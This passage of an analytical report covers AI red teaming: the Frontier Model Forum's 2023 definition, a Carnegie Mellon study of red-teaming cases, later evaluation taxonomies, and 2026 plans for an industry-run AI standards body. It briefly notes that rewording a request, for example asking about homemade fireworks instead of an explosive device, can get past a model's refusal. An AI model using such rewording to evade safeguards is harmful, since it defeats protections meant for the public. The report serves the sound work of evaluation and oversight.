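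It is less certain that such help carries over to a laboratory, where much of the skill is hard to put into words. Anthropic ran a laboratory trial in 2024 and saw no benefit from its model, but only eight people took part, the procedures were basic, and even those without the model did surprisingly well. Their success suggests that practical skill may be less of a barrier than many experts assume, which would make good written advice more dangerous. Anthropic then helped to sponsor a larger laboratory study through the Frontier Model Forum. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a paper on a randomised trial with novices, points out that high scores on biology questions don't show whether a novice can draw out a model's knowledge and apply it during long, complicated work.

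For novel weapons, Anthropic still relies heavily on expert opinion, and the experts don't always agree. They rated the help from Mythos 5.1 from 0 to 4, where 4 means insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. Anthropic also reports that the model made errors of scale, presented guesses as figures and rarely had new ideas. Users who knew enough to challenge the model tended to catch the errors, while others carried them forward. This fits the company's 2023 argument about reliability.

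An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agrees that the model probably doesn't cross the threshold for novel weapons. It criticises the small number of experts, possibly fewer than ten, and the lack of a disclosed third-party check. The second criticism is serious because Anthropic keeps much of the evidence confidential and has a commercial interest in the verdict. Anthropic itself called for impartial evaluators in July 2023.

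Anthropic now has many more tests than in 2023, when it called red teaming "more art than science", but the final judgment is still partly an art. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by "vibes", without saying what score would have crossed the threshold. He agrees that Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's November 2026 model, is below the threshold, but he isn't convinced that this method will give advance warning of a model that crosses it.

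## How outsiders judged the brief and what became of its definition

Few outsiders commented on the brief. The harshest criticism came from the commenter who had objected to the Bing Chat case study. Responding to the Forum's announcement in October 2023, the commenter called the brief almost worthless because it established no best practices or commitments and consisted mostly of four companies describing what they had done. The commenter thought the Forum would be useful mainly if its members shared tests and standards that governments could later make binding.

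The complaint about commitments is correct, since a company could endorse the brief without changing anything it did. But the brief was not "worthless", because its case studies let readers compare four companies' accounts, and researchers soon used them as evidence.

### An academic study of the four cases

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University made the most use of the brief, in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024). They quoted the Forum's admission that the term lacked a clear definition, and they analysed six cases, including all four from the brief. The other two were the DEF CON contest and an earlier Anthropic project in which crowdworkers (people hired online for small tasks) attacked one of the company's models. For a definition, they quoted the executive order, which they also found vague.

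The six exercises had little in common. The testers were hand-picked experts in some, crowds in others, and language models in the rest. Two exercises lasted six or seven months before release, while crowd members spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task. People in a hurry tended to return to whatever harm was easiest to produce, so harder attacks may have gone untested. Feffer and colleagues also noticed that some early work described as red teaming, including Microsoft's, was closer to open-ended exploration of a base model's abilities than to a stress test.

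The public could see specific examples of harmful behaviour in only three of the six cases. Two of these, GPT-4 and Gopher, are in the brief. The third is the crowdworker project, from which Anthropic released all 38,961 attacks. No organiser published the full cost of its exercise, although that figure would reveal little to an attacker and would help a university or nonprofit judge whether it could afford a similar test.

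Every exercise found harmful or risky behaviour, but none led to a decision against releasing the model. Feffer and colleagues point to a conflict of interest, since a company's own team may never recommend blocking a launch, and outside testers who would recommend it often have no power to stop one. The finding that no release was blocked is weaker than it sounds, because Gopher was a research model, not a product awaiting launch, and a company can reasonably release a model after fixing the problems testers found. However, companies often published too little about their fixes for outsiders to tell whether they had worked.

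Feffer and colleagues conclude that offering red teaming as the answer to every safety worry "verges on security theater", meaning precautions that reassure people without protecting them much. They don't dismiss the practice, which in every case exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They also concede that companies may do better work in private than they describe in public. This limits what the study can establish, because a company that doesn't mention a step may still have taken it.

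The researchers also surveyed 104 papers on red teaming and jailbreaking. In 42 of them, people used AI to help produce or judge the tests, and in 20 they did everything by hand. Another 28 described attacks on a particular part of a system, such as its training data, and 14 described using a program that kept altering a prompt until something went wrong.

Sixty-nine of the papers dealt only with what Feffer and colleagues call dissentive risks, such as hate speech, where people disagree about what counts as harmful. Nineteen dealt only with consentive risks, such as leaks of private information, which Feffer and colleagues think everyone would reject. They believe this balance is wrong. But their division is hard to maintain. They class insecure code as something no model should ever produce, yet a computer security lecturer might want an example for students. The distinction is still useful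 for reading the Forum's definition, because "harmful outputs" covers both a leaked phone number and a tasteless joke, and people are likely to agree only about the phone number.

### Questions that fill gaps in the brief

Feffer and colleagues end with a list of questions for red teams to answer before, during and after an exercise. Many concern points the Forum left open.

| Left open in the brief | What Feffer and colleagues would ask |
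|---|---|
| Who tests | How many testers come from outside the company? What expertise do they have, and what might they overlook? |
| Access and time | Which version of the model do they test, and with which safeguards? Is there a time limit? |
| The attacker | Do the testers have the resources that a real adversary would have? |
| Success | How much risk is acceptable? Could somebody else reproduce the exercise? |
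| Publication | Who will see the report, and when? What justifies withholding details? |
| Responsibility for fixes | Who carries out the mitigation, and how will anyone check that it works? |

Microsoft's case study of Bing Chat leaves some of these questions unanswered. It gives the number of testers, their professions, the versions they tested and their weekly schedule, but it doesn't specify what level of risk would have delayed the launch or who could have ordered a delay.

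The questions have no required answers, so a company could complete the list by replying that it had no outside testers and no threshold. Feffer and colleagues call the list a starting point, as the Forum called its brief. They go further in asking for regulations or best practices on reporting. At a minimum, they want reports to cover the resources used, success against goals set in advance, the mitigations that followed, and any other evaluations of the same model.

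They also studied the public comments NIST had requested on the red teaming provisions of the executive order. Companies, academics and civil society groups wanted a clearer definition, and even firms experienced in red teaming wanted concrete guidance. The Forum had published what it called a common definition shortly before the order, but this evidently hadn't settled what the term meant.

Later studies judge the practice of red teaming rather than the brief. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that red teaming focuses too narrowly on flaws in individual models and neglects the people and institutions around them. Microsoft's 2025 paper on red teaming 100 products is more favourable, as expected from a team describing its own work, but it also warns that the work of securing AI systems will never be complete. Neither paper shows whether the Forum's definition improved anything.

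### What the Forum did with its definition

In October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum promised to build on its definition and case studies. By September 2026 it listed 18 issue briefs, of which only the 2023 brief had "red teaming" in its title and five others had "evaluation" or "evaluations". None of its five technical reports, published in 2025 and 2026, had "red teaming" in the title. Titles can't show whether the old wording reappears inside the documents.

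The Forum did produce more practical advice under the newer name. It interviewed safety experts from its member companies and held workshops with them to prepare a paper published in July 2024. *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* recommends consulting subject specialists at every stage and testing both the model and the finished system. It also recommends that evaluators often measure marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people can already do. For example, a model that repeats instructions for making explosives adds little danger if a web search turns up the same instructions.

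The Forum advises evaluators to vary their wording, because a model may refuse a question about an explosive device but answer one about homemade fireworks. It also advises them to test ordinary use as well as deliberate attacks. As a compromise, the Forum suggests that a company publish some of its test questions and keep the rest private, so that outsiders can judge the quality of the test but developers can't train a model on all the answers.

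The commenter had looked for best practices like these nine months earlier and found none. They are still recommendations, and no member promised to follow them. The Forum doesn't use the term "red teaming" anywhere in the document, even though the term originally meant testing against deliberate attacks.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, published in December 2024, defines red teaming by quoting the executive order instead of the 2023 brief. It misquotes the order by adding "model or" before "system", and gives the order's number as 14410 instead of 14110. The added words suit the Forum, whose members build models, but change little in practice.

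More importantly, the Forum now wrote that people usually distinguish red teaming from capability evaluations by how far the testers simulate a particular threat actor. Its 2023 definition had left the attacker out. The Forum also distinguished more clearly between finding a problem and measuring it. Red teamers identify and rank risks, which evaluators can then measure more systematically. In 2023 it had treated both steps as one process. The new account is better on both points, but the Forum didn't mention that it differed from the old one.

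The taxonomy also sorts tests by purpose. A maximal capability evaluation looks for the most dangerous things a model can do before developers add safeguards. A safeguard evaluation checks how well the safeguards work. An uplift study compares people who have the model with people who have only other resources, such as web search.

These categories describe the 2023 case studies more precisely than "red teaming" does. Microsoft's weekly tests of Bing Chat, with its protections in place, were mostly a safeguard evaluation. Anthropic's biosecurity experts mainly looked for the most dangerous help a model could give, so their work was closer to a maximal capability evaluation. OpenAI's testers compared GPT-4 with search engines, which addressed the same question as an uplift study but without separate groups of participants.

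In OpenAI's paper on external red teaming, Ahmad and colleagues also preferred the executive order's definition to the Forum's. The order had the authority of the US government and applied to every kind of AI system, which probably made it more convenient to cite. There is no clear sign that a regulator or standards organisation adopted the Forum's wording. The Forum itself replaced its definition with the order's in its later taxonomy, and President Trump revoked the order a month after the taxonomy appeared.

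### Who sets the standards now

The revocation also ended the order's instruction to NIST to write guidelines for red teaming, but work on wider testing standards continued. In September 2025 the Frontier Model Forum commented on NIST's outline of a standard for testing, evaluation, verification and validation. In June 2026 the American National Standards Institute's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited companies, officials, academics and civil society groups to help write a framework for the most advanced models. INCITS, a US standards committee, is handling that work, which covers the whole process of managing risk, not only testing.

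A more basic difficulty, according to *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (Roberts and Ziosi, 2025), is great uncertainty about what to standardise for advanced AI, when, and who should do it. In 2026 three of the Forum's four founders, all but Microsoft, offered to help settle these questions.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body in July. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, companies would submit models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first and later required for deploying a model in the United States. Hassabis modelled the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers and is funded by the industry and supervised by a government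 agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission.

The Trump administration was considering a similar watchdog that month, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, reportedly advised President Trump against an industry standards body (Gold, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, 2026). A draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration.

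Anthropic, OpenAI and Google went ahead anyway with plans for an AI standards body. They had begun talks before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for coordination on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three planned to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its tentative name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). There was no news of a launch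 by early December.

*谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's Chinese summary of The Information's report, gives the fullest account of the planned duties. The body would support third-party testing before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and certify independent auditors. It would also spell out how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments, which would include the red teaming they promised at the White House in 2023. The planners hadn't decided whether the body should test models itself, partly because a centre in the US Commerce Department already does some of this. These details come from unnamed people familiar with the plans and may change.

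The best argument for an industry body is that the companies have the necessary expertise. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, argues that existing government systems are poorly suited to detecting the risks or judging the companies' mitigations, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026). Common rules could also ease competitive pressure, because a company that delays a model for extra tests loses ground to rivals that don't have to run them. The Council on Foreign Relations article, whose three authors include former AI officials from NIST and the National Security Agency, accepts that a FINRA-style body could be reasonable if it answers to a government agency.

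FINRA has a government supervisor, and its rules require public members of its board to outnumber those from the industry. The companies' plan, as reported, lacks such checks, so it resembles FINRA mostly in who would pay. The article likens companies that fund their own evaluators to bond issuers that paid the agencies rating their bonds, an arrangement that damaged public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. It would let AI companies pay for shared testing tools, but it would allow no company money to influence the definitions of "safe" and "tested".

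The Forum's brief is a small example of what outside critics want to prevent, because the companies that had promised to red team their models wrote a definition that covered everything they had already done. But the Forum's 2024 advice on evaluations shows that companies can write useful guidance on methods. This suggests a division of labour in which industry specialists work out how to test, and people with no stake in the result decide what a model has to pass.

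Critics of self-regulation propose a similar limit. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group ARI, welcomes technical advice from developers but insists that those who may gain from weak oversight can't write their own rules. It notes that developers have weakened their own safety commitments over the past year. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, sees at most a limited role for self-regulation alongside public oversight and warns against rules that entrench a few established companies.

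The danger of entrenchment is greatest in deciding which models count as "frontier". According to 李, the new body would set the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation. Meta and many developers of open models would probably not be in the first round but could come under the standards later. Some people in the industry fear that these developers would have little say in writing those standards. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another organisation would solve the problem, and said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry about risks by founding a new body.
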